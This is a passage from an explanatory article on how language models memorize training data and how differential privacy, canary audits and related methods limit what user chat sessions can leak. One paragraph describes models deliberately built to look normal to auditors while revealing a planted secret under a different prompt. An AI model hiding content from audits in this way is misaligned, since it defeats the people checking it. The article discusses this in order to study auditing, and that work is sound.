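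Other estimates vary with the task and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the Morris figure with an earlier one, based on invented biographies, into a range of 2 to 4 bits. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a small model, and 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight when they trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels.

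In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) think that earlier studies trained too briefly and that their estimates were too low. In their own tiny models, the number of facts that fit grew exponentially with the model's width. But the models' vocabulary table also grew with the number of facts, and its weights can store information too, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed number of weights can hold an exponentially growing amount of data.

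Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token, so the model cannot have stored more than a small fraction of the text.

The model could still have stored any particular session. If a session of 5,000 tokens contains 15,000 bits that the model could not have learned from the rest of the data, storing them would take about one two-millionth of its capacity. The change of variables alone, at perhaps 300 bits, would take a hundred-millionth. The capacity limit forces training to leave out most details, but it does not determine which ones. Surprising tokens change the weights more, and repeated passages change them more often, so the details that remain are unlikely to be a random sample.

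The results on ordinary text are more reassuring. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough deduplicated web text, the models completed passages from the training data almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues also predict that a standard membership test will fail for the average passage in most modern models. But these results are averages over 64-token snippets of web pages, so they may not hold for unusual text such as an unpublished lemma.

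How much a model memorizes also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition, either by imitation of worked answers or by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. It also stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets planted in the answers. The adapter trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning therefore protects an arbitrary number better than a proof idea, which a capable model has a real chance of guessing.

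### Skills that many sessions share

The companies' position is more convincing for skills that appear throughout the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, they estimated how much each of 5 million sampled training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Retraining without each document would have taken far too much computation, so they relied on influence functions, which use the slope of the loss to approximate the effect of removing a document.

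The answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. It almost never appeared there for the mathematical questions. Documents that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions, and many of them showed the method in a formula or in code. Each document usually had less influence than in the factual case. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many documents without relying heavily on any one of them.

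But the study used easy mathematics, namely two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. The method for finding a slope appears in countless textbooks and programs, so a model doesn't need any single document to learn it. The study does not test what happens when only one document contains the method. In Feldman's terms, it covers the top row of the table, while the mathematician's idea belongs in one of the lower rows.

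A company can therefore hope to separate a common method from the sessions that contain it. If sixty users work through the same kind of integral, the model can learn the technique from what their sessions share, and retaining the names and numbers that differ would help it little. But if a session contains an unpublished change of variables, the model can't learn the method without retaining private content, because the method is the private content.

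Some measures of memorization miss this problem. Brown and colleagues count only what a model reveals about its training data to someone who already knows the true patterns behind the data. A correct proof idea that works on future problems is one of those patterns, so learning it counts as legitimate. By this measure, a model could have memorized nothing from the session and still explain the change of variables to a rival. Feldman's measure would detect the session's effect because it compares models trained with and without the session.

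A method that recurs in many sessions may still come from one person, for example if the mathematician kept returning to the same proof. Differential privacy makes the distinction between shared and one-off methods precise, at the level of either sessions or users.

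## Theory: what differential privacy guarantees, and for whom

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training procedure, so nobody can see it by inspecting a finished model. Its definition compares two data sets that are identical except that one contains an extra unit of data, such as one session. A procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair $D$ and $D'$, in either order, and every set of outcomes $O$,

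$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small extra probability $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, the unit would have no influence on the outcome. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the factor is about 7.4, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is about 3,000. Engineers set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of units, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen session in full could satisfy the definition.

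"Any outcome" covers much more than recitation. Suppose someone asks the trained model about the mathematician's inequality, and the outcome is that an expert finds the change of variables in the answer, in whatever notation. If this would happen once in a thousand tries without the session in training, then at $\varepsilon = 2$ it can happen at most 7.4 times in a thousand with the session included. The same limit applies to membership inference, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused sessions can correctly flag at most 7.4% of used ones. The limit also applies to anything people later do with the model, such as training another model on its output, as long as they don't go back to the session itself.

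The protection is weaker for ideas that the model might have found anyway. If the model would find the change of variables 30% of the time without the session, its failure rate is 70%. DP at $\varepsilon = 2$ allows the session to reduce that rate by a factor of up to 7.4, to 9.5%, which would raise the success rate to about 90%.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, describe each round in four steps, and a separate calculation then gives the privacy loss for the whole run:

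1. **Sample.** Each unit enters the batch independently, with a small probability $q$.
2. **Clip.** The software computes a separate gradient $g$ for each unit and shortens it if it is longer than a fixed limit $C$: $\bar g = g \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g\rVert)$.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size.
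4. **Update.** It changes the weights using only this noisy average.

A program called a privacy accountant then uses $q$, $\sigma$ and $T$ to calculate how much all $T$ rounds together could reveal about one unit. Engineers often choose $\varepsilon$ first and search for the smallest $\sigma$ that achieves it.

Clipping removes the extra influence that surprising text has in ordinary training. If $C$ is 1, a session whose gradient has length 40 counts for no more than one whose gradient has length 1. The noise then hides any single unit's clipped contribution, while contributions that many units share add up and stand out from the noise.

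Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, illustrates how one sequence's influence compares with the noise. At its release in 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025). Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 text sequences, with $\sigma$ at about 0.61. Since the data set has 13 trillion tokens, a given sequence would be used about four times and could push the weights by a total of about $4C$ in some direction. The random noise in that direction would typically add up to about $0.61 \times \sqrt{100{,}000}\,C \approx 194C$. A pattern shared by a million sequences could push the weights by up to $4{,}000{,}000C$.

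The guarantee depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues point out that their $\varepsilon$ covers the reported run but, as is common in the field, not the pilot runs they used to choose the settings. The random numbers must stay secret, and the party running the training must be trustworthy, since it sees all the data. Privacy loss also adds up when data is reused. If a company keeps a chat for five years and trains five models on it, each at $\varepsilon = 2$, the guarantee for all five together can be as weak as $\varepsilon = 10$, a factor of about 22,000.

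### The privacy unit

A DP guarantee protects one privacy unit at a time, and the company chooses what counts as a unit. VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google made these sequences by packing documents together, so one document may be spread over several of them. If $k$ units contain the same idea, the guarantee for the idea is

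$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where $D'$ now lacks all $k$ units. This is called group privacy. Suppose the mathematician discusses the proof in two sessions of 5,000 tokens each, and the idea comes up throughout. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the choice of unit makes an enormous difference:

| Privacy unit | Units containing the idea | Largest factor |
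| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | About 10 | $e^{20}$, about 485 million |
| Session | 2 | $e^{4}$, about 55 |
| User | 1 | $e^{2}$, about 7.4 |

With a factor of 485 million, the bound would allow a model's chance of finding the idea to rise from one in a billion to almost one in two, which is no protection in practice. The second term grows too. With VaultGemma's $\delta$, it reaches about 0.8% at ten units and passes 100% at thirteen, after which the bound doesn't protect even a random password. A company that announced "we train on chats with $\varepsilon = 2$" would tell the mathematician very little unless it also named the unit.

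Protecting whole sessions would be enough for someone who mentions an idea once, but not for a mathematician who returns to the proof in thirty sessions, because the factor would be $e^{60}$. If the unit is the user, the number of sessions makes no difference, but a coauthor who discusses the same proof from another account counts as a second user and brings the factor back to 55.

Training data can also repeat a message that the user sent only once. The application resends earlier messages with each new one, so a company that turned every exchange in a twelve-turn conversation into a separate training example could include the opening message in all twelve.

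The idea may not leak even though the bound is weak. Group privacy describes the worst case for any DP procedure, and researchers have proved tighter bounds for DP-SGD in particular. By the rough arithmetic above, ten sequences could shift VaultGemma's weights by about $40C$, which is still well below the noise. The mathematician would probably be safer than the table suggests, but would still have no useful guarantee.

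### What VaultGemma lost, and what it still memorized

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size that was trained without DP. It scores 52% against 71% on ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, and 11% against 40% on the trivia test TriviaQA. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training data and design may explain some of the gap.

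In return, it seemed to have memorized nothing. The team drew about a million samples evenly from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, while all the non-private Gemma models sometimes did.

In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, got a different result by choosing harder cases. They began with 15,000 sequences of 100 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each sequence appeared there at least five times, its first half had only one continuation in the Pile, and its second half did not just repeat the first. Of these, 14,460 were usable after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly and 12.6% approximately, with at most a tenth of the tokens wrong. Gemma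 2 2B, a larger non-private model, completed 10.9% exactly and 17.1% approximately.

This is consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. Five copies raise the factor to about 22,000, and VaultGemma may have trained on many more, because the web contains copies that the Pile does not and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. Diwan and colleagues agree that their result is compatible with protection for single records.

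Repetition in the training data most likely explains the completions, at least where the text was hard to guess. In one example, VaultGemma correctly supplied the last 20 characters of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters. Nobody could guess those characters, so the $\delta$ term limits how often the model could produce them. By the group formula, that limit is about 0.8% of the time if the model trained on ten copies and 46% if it trained on twelve. If VaultGemma reliably produces an unguessable string, either it trained on about a dozen copies or more, or the training did not meet its stated guarantee. Other sequences may be boilerplate that the model could partly infer from similar text.

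The study can't settle the point because Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and did not test a matching set of sequences that occur only once. They also tried 200 simple prompts to look for personal details. Two replies contained details of real people, but the researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

All the sequences in the main test came from public text, so the test revealed no one's secret. It does not show that VaultGemma would recite a private message it had seen once. A lemma that the mathematician pastes at the top of every session is closer to the text the model did memorize.

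### Guessable secrets and blind audits

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out what DP implies for extraction. Suppose an attacker may submit a list of $m$ guesses after questioning the model as much as they like. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of success for someone with the same background knowledge who has only a model trained without the secret. Then

$$\Pr[\text{extraction}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

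The new part of their result is that, without further assumptions, nobody can improve on the exact form of this bound. For any level of risk there is a threshold for $\kappa$: below it, every DP procedure with the given $\varepsilon$ keeps the secret safe to that level, and above it, some procedure does not. They also express the condition in bits. To keep the risk below $\tau$ (for $\tau$ up to one half, and ignoring $\delta$), it is enough that the secret has at least

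$$\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

bits of min-entropy, which measures how hard the likeliest guess is. For one guess, a 1% risk and $\varepsilon = 2$, that comes to 9.5 bits, or a chance of one in about 740 that the best guess is right. A random password easily meets this condition. A proof idea may meet it this year and fail it next year, because a stronger model is more likely to find the idea unaided. The rival would then also need the mathematician's session less.

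Che and colleagues also give an exact limit on how much one example can change the model's expected score, a measure of memorization much like Feldman's. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, this change cannot exceed 0.76 for one copy of the example, 0.86 for two, or 0.99995 for ten.

In practice, DP training can do far better than these limits. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model with DP, at $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 16, they measured no memorization of planted strings and extracted none, even with eight copies of a string. Without DP, average memorization rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.55 for eight.

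The bounds also show when an audit is uninformative. Auditors often plant a canary, a unique string, in the training data and later check whether the model learned it. Extracting a canary that is easy to guess is not evidence of a leak. In a test at $\varepsilon = 4$, guessing from the original model alone reproduced 32% of the canaries below the entropy threshold and none of the 39 above it.

Many other audits look only at how well the model predicts the secret's own text, which can overstate or understate the risk that an attacker could extract it. Che and colleagues built models in which such an audit correctly detects memorization, although an attacker has almost no chance of picking out the secret from many equally likely decoys. They also built models that look normal on the original text but reveal the secret in response to a different prompt. Building the second kind requires someone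 who controls the training and wants to fool the auditor, so these models are not evidence that ordinary models contain secrets hidden this way. A valid DP guarantee, by contrast, covers every prompt, including those that no auditor has tried.

### Protecting whole users

Some people supply far more data than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied emails by employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had two messages in the training set, but one had 5,049. A guarantee for each email would give the median sender some protection, but it would give the sender of 5,049 emails no meaningful protection.

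They tested two ways to protect the whole sender. One keeps at most $k$ emails from each person and adds enough noise to protect all $k$ together. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, samples people instead of emails, averages the gradients from several of a person's emails, and clips that average. Someone with thousands of emails then has no more influence on a training step than someone with two.

This protection made the model's predictions less accurate. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender, the first method gave a perplexity of 19.5 without DP, 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The model was small, with 125 million parameters, and the data set was tiny by the standards of a chatbot company.

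Phone keyboards have used user-level DP on a much larger scale. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the language model that predicts the next word in Microsoft's SwiftKey on what people typed, with $\varepsilon = 14$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$. With data from 1.9 million users, DP lowered next-word accuracy from 17.05% to 16.31%. With 6.8 million users, accuracy fell only from 17.27% to 17.17%, because the same noise was spread over more contributions. But $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee is weak for anything the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing without the user's data.

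Google's keyboard, Gboard, combines DP with federated learning, a way for many devices to train a shared model. In the original version, each phone computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to the server. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) say in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that this keeps the raw typing on the device.

A model can still learn private content when the data stays on the phone, and the model updates the phone sends out can reveal that content too. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words and reconstructed whole sentences in attacks on Gboard's next-word model. Adding some noise on each phone did not stop the attacks. Federated learning determines who handles the data, and DP can be added to limit how much the trained model can depend on it.

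Google has since added formal guarantees. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained more than twenty Gboard models with DP, using at least 6,500 devices in each round. The privacy unit was a device, which is equivalent to a user for anyone with only one device. For seven models that rank candidate words, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 5.13 to 9.56 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, which gives factors $e^\varepsilon$ of about 170 to 14,000. In live tests, next-word models trained with DP did about as well as the non-private models they replaced for US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese. Google decided to require DP for all future Gboard language models.

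*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that improves the guarantee by training on secure hardware on Google's servers. Phones upload encrypted typing data to this hardware, which runs only programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can inspect how the training provides DP. Because all the data is uploaded before training starts, the system can space out each device's contributions in the best way for privacy. The English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy loss fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on a related scale called zCDP. By the standard conversion, the upper bound on $\varepsilon$ fell from 8.3 to 4.7 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

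So user-level DP works in products that millions of people use, but the models in these products are very small and predict words; they can't do tasks like explaining a proof. The Gboard models of 2023 had between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters.

### The cost for larger models

DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight, which makes large models especially difficult to train. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the best way to use a given amount of computing power, based on training models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at many noise levels. With DP, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller than without it, and the freed computing power went into larger batches, which dilute the noise. Beyond a certain point, extra computing power hardly helped without more people's data or a higher $\varepsilon$.

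These results are for training from scratch. A company that wants to protect only its users' sessions could train a base model on other data without DP, then apply DP only when training on the sessions. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the earlier training data exposed, which is a fair objection to calling the whole model private. This approach would still protect the sessions, provided none of them were also in the base model's training data.

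Reinforcement learning may be a promising stage for differentially private training. Zhao and colleagues gave the first DP guarantee for training in which a program checks a model's answers to set problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model tries each problem eight times, and the training software combines the eight attempts into one gradient before clipping, so the number of attempts doesn't affect the guarantee.

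At $\varepsilon = 8$, this kept 85% of the improvement from non-private training on MATH (competition problems) and 90% on GSM8K (school word problems), but only 45% on commonsense questions. Rewarding correct answers added 2.65 points on MATH over a control run with the same noise but no such reward. The gain was only 1.3 points under a scorer that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so about half of it came from learning how to present answers. With the noise of a much stricter guarantee, $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy on MATH fell by at most 1.2 points.

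This is fairly direct evidence that a model can improve at mathematics from about 7,000 problems without depending much on any one of them, but the gains were small and the problems were of familiar kinds. The privacy guarantee covered a single problem with its answer, so it would be much weaker for someone who supplied thirty related problems.

### The objection from rare experts

DP makes the model learn what everybody knows and ignore what only the best users know. A company might object because its most valuable sessions come from a few experts, but DP is meant to work this way. The bound applies equally to helpful and harmful outcomes. If one session lets the model explain the change of variables to a student, the model can explain it to a rival too, and DP can't limit the second without limiting the first.

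The loss can be large. In the invented example based on Feldman's theory, the model gained eight percentage points by storing problems it had seen only once, and a strict session-level guarantee would remove most of that gain. The model would also lose some shared knowledge, because the noise can obscure facts that appear several times.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary places. Without noise, a small pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often. Each pass had only about 600 examples, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a company's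 training run.

Models trained with DP may also make false statements where they lack knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported about 40% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50% of Gemma 3 1B's. An expert who asks such a model about an unusual subject may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

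A company can still learn from experts who agree to teach the model. It could ask the mathematician for permission to use the proof, pay for it, and train on it outside the DP guarantee. It could also wait until the proof is published. But it can't learn the key step from a single private session and also promise that the session made almost no difference to whether the model knows it.

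## Experiments with planted secrets

Differential privacy limits what training can leak in the worst case. Researchers measure how much ordinary training leaks by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then checking whether the model memorized them.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the standard design. The tester takes a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ...", fills the blank at random, and puts the sentence into the training data a chosen number of times. After training, the tester ranks all the possible fillings by the probability the model gives them. Since only chance picked the true number, a model that never saw it has no reason to rank it above the rest. Exposure measures how far up the list training has moved it:

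$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true one})$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so its maximum exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 29.9 bits, which it reaches if the true number ranks first. At rank one million, exposure is about 10 bits. At rank 500 million, halfway down the list, it is 1 bit, which is typical of chance.

In one test, Carlini and colleagues trained a small network on 5 MB of financial news with the number 281265017 planted in it. That number ranked first among the billion possible nine-digit sequences, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. Anyone who let the model complete the sentence with the most likely digit at each step would still have missed the secret, because the most likely first digit was 0. High exposure therefore means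 that an attacker who searches systematically can find the secret, not that an ordinary user will stumble on it.

The same test found much less memorization in Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and learns from the emails of millions of users. In a training run of over a billion sequences, the rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even a canary planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10 bits, too low for the Carlini team's extraction methods to find it.

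### How many repetitions it takes

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how many times a secret must appear in the training data before it can be extracted. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They trained each model on the full data three times. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether its answer contained the secret.

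From Meta's Llama 3.2 1B they recovered 16% of the secrets that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the rate was already 47% at 5 copies. For Gemma 3 1B, it was only 8% at 20 copies but 62% at 50. VaultGemma reached 46% at 50 copies, since its privacy guarantee covers the data Google first trained it on and not what someone else trains it on later. (When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the models with DP, they extracted nothing.)

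The groups contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2 with different numbers of copies. They recovered none at one copy, 36% at 5 and 90% at 10. Repetition was clearly the cause, but there is no universal threshold. For several models, the lowest number of copies at which any secret was recovered changed between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

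Exposure only weakly predicted which secrets Noor and colleagues extracted. When an extracted secret is compared with one they did not extract, the extracted one had the higher exposure only about 69% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

A model can also memorize equally repeated secrets to very different degrees, depending on when they appear in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is 13.3 bits. Among codes that appeared eight times, with a constant step size, those shown early in training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits and those shown late had 13.3. When the step size shrank towards the end of training, as it often does in practice,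 the order reversed, with medians of 8.8 bits for early codes and 1.3 for late ones.

A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits in a run where every code appeared four times, but 13.3 bits in a run that also included more frequent codes. Perhaps the frequent codes taught the model that a name goes with a number, which made the rarer pairs easier to store. A company's finding of "no memorization below eight repetitions" may therefore not hold for a training run with different canaries.

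In pretraining, the long first stage on general text, memorization depends on how often a secret appears relative to everything else. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions up to 256 times each. Given the same number of copies, models trained on the smaller data set memorized a text better. Models could also forget secrets that appeared only early on. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a large corpus and placing it early in training.

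User sessions usually enter training after pretraining, through imitation of good replies, ratings or reinforcement learning. These stages use far less data, so each session is less diluted than it would be in pretraining, and less training follows it. A shrinking step size may offset some of this.

### Near-copies that add up

Someone who works on a proof for a semester rarely pastes exactly the same text twice. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) studied how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They further trained four models of roughly one to three billion parameters on data that contained a 100-token canary and altered versions of it. They then measured how well a membership test could detect the original wording, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

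A version with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, and a version with half the tokens replaced had 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting one random token between each run of 20 reduced the effect only to 0.83. Inverting the relative order of a tenth of the token pairs reduced it more, to about half.

If the mathematician pastes a 100-token statement of the lemma into thirty sessions, changing about ten tokens each time, the thirty versions count as 18 exact copies, at 0.6 each. In Noor and colleagues' tests, 10 copies were enough to extract most secrets from two of the four models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different secrets and training, but a user could plausibly make a secret extractable without ever repeating a message.

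Deduplication, the usual remedy, removes repeated text before training but misses many near-copies. A common version deletes any run of 50 tokens that occurs twice. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages that occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large public data set already stripped of near-identical documents. For each passage, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of the original would also have survived the 50-token rule. The passages were among the most repeated in web text, such as template articles about French villages, and the study did not look at chats.

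A news article from Imperial College London, where the researchers work, applies the result to a confidential project (Ntumba, 2026, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*). One colleague asks a chatbot to improve an email summary, another to rewrite some slides, and a third to draft talking points. The experiments support this example less well than the article's other one, in which a single person keeps refining the same plan. The results depended on shared phrases, and three documents on one subject may have few exact phrases in common.

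Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the words, counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, depending on which model wrote them. Those that kept more of the original wording counted for more. A version with 15 tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, counted for 0.43, more than any paraphrase. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on wording rather than meaning, though they say larger models may behave differently.

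The test scored only the original wording, so a low score doesn't show that a model failed to learn the idea. A model could learn the change of variables from thirty differently worded explanations and still score close to zero.

### What the model learns when the user's turn is masked

When companies train a chatbot to imitate good replies, they often mask the user's turn so that only the reply counts towards the loss. A secret that the reply repeats might still be as exposed as any other.

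Schwarzschild and colleagues found that whether a model memorizes a secret in its training replies depends on whether the secret is also visible in the user's turn. In their bank examples, the reply always ended with the customer's four-digit code. They trained one model on examples where the user's message also contained the code, and another on examples where the message said "[redacted]" instead. They then tested both models with the code hidden. When the code had been visible in training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, which is about chance level. When it had been redacted, exposure reached the 13.3-bit maximum by 16 appearances.

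The first model had learned to copy the code from the message. When the researchers put a different code there, the model repeated the new one every time. This fits how training works, because when the code appears a few lines earlier, the model already predicts it with near certainty and has almost nothing left to learn.

This is reassuring for a mathematician who states the change of variables and gets it back in the reply. But sessions often run differently. The mathematician might ask about the inequality, reject two wrong answers, and only then explain the trick. A company wants its model to be right the first time, so it has a reason to train the model on the first question paired with the final, correct solution. The trick would then appear only in the reply, like the redacted code. A privacy filter could accidentally cause the same problem by removing a number from the user's message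 but missing it in the reply.

Many replies fall in between because they rework what the user wrote. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model a scrambled code and trained it to type the unscrambled version. Reversing the order of characters left exposure at 1.2 to 1.9 bits after four appearances, close to the result for plain copying. Reversing blocks of eight characters and shifting each character four places along the alphabet raised exposure to 8.8 bits, out of a possible 14.3. The harder it was to work out the secret from the prompt, the more the model stored. A strong model can easily restate a proof in new notation, so training on such a reply may store little of the proof, but the study tested only codes.

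Secrets that appear in the user's turn but not in the reply seem to leave weak traces in the model. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on real German hospital records to write follow-up plans. The patients' names were in the input but not in the plans. Given the 50 tokens before a name and its first letter, Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but the number of different names it got right stayed at 15. Without the first letter, it got one name right both before and after. For the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning lowered several of these counts.

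Szep and colleagues call this a substantial risk, but the untrained models' scores show that many of the names were guessable. Repetition also explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced a name. Some of the most frequent names were in page headers, which were useless for the task, and the models memorized those only when the learning rate (the step size) was ten times larger. Repeating a given secret makes it easier to extract, as Noor and colleagues showed, but a company can't tell which secrets in a mixed set of real documents are at risk just by counting how often each one appears.

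### Rare secrets among easy examples

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for training habits that cause memorization. In one experiment, they wrote fictional files on job applicants and asked the model for each applicant's portal number. An unstated rule determined each number from six details in the file. The model learned the rule when it was simple and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to find, it tied each number to the applicant's name instead, as Feldman's theory predicts.

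Longer training, higher learning rates and smaller data sets all increased memorization. Engineers often limit training time by stopping when the model no longer improves on held-out examples. This removed much of the memorization but protected rare secrets least. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples, each containing a random "favorite number", into a training set of 2,000 ordinary files. When the model trained on the 20 examples alone, it stopped improving on held-out examples after one pass. When it trained on the mixed set, it kept improving on the ordinary files for several more passes, and by the end it had memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly. One research proof among thousands of homework questions would face the same risk of being memorized.

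Their remedy compares two models as training proceeds. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the model they intend to release on the other. For each token they compute the released model's advantage:

$$\text{TRA}_t = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Patterns that occur in both halves raise both probabilities and cancel out, leaving only what is specific to the released model's half. TRAP adds a penalty of $w \cdot \max(0, \text{TRA}_t - \epsilon)$ to the loss. At $w = 1$, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary training gradient for any token whose advantage exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, so the model stops learning that token but keeps learning the rest.

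On the mixture with 20 secrets, TRAP brought leakage close to the level of an untrained model and raised the loss by only a few thousandths of a unit. DP came close to that level only with a much larger drop in accuracy. But TRAP offers no guarantee, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it, and the released model learns from only half the data.

A chatbot company would also have to split its data by user. If the mathematician's thirty sessions fell into both halves, the reference model could learn the proof too, the advantage would shrink, and the penalty might never apply. If the split worked, TRAP would keep the model from learning the change of variables itself, as DP would, because nothing in the other half of the data supports it.

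### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

How much a model memorizes from a session depends heavily on the stage at which the session enters training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) used the same synthetic Python examples at different stages, then gave the finished model the start of each one. They counted an example as memorized if the model continued it almost word for word and a control model that had not trained on it did not. Some examples contained invented file paths with people's names.

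| How the examples entered training | Code examples memorized | Planted file paths reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct training on preferences | 18–20% | 0.6% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% | Not tested |

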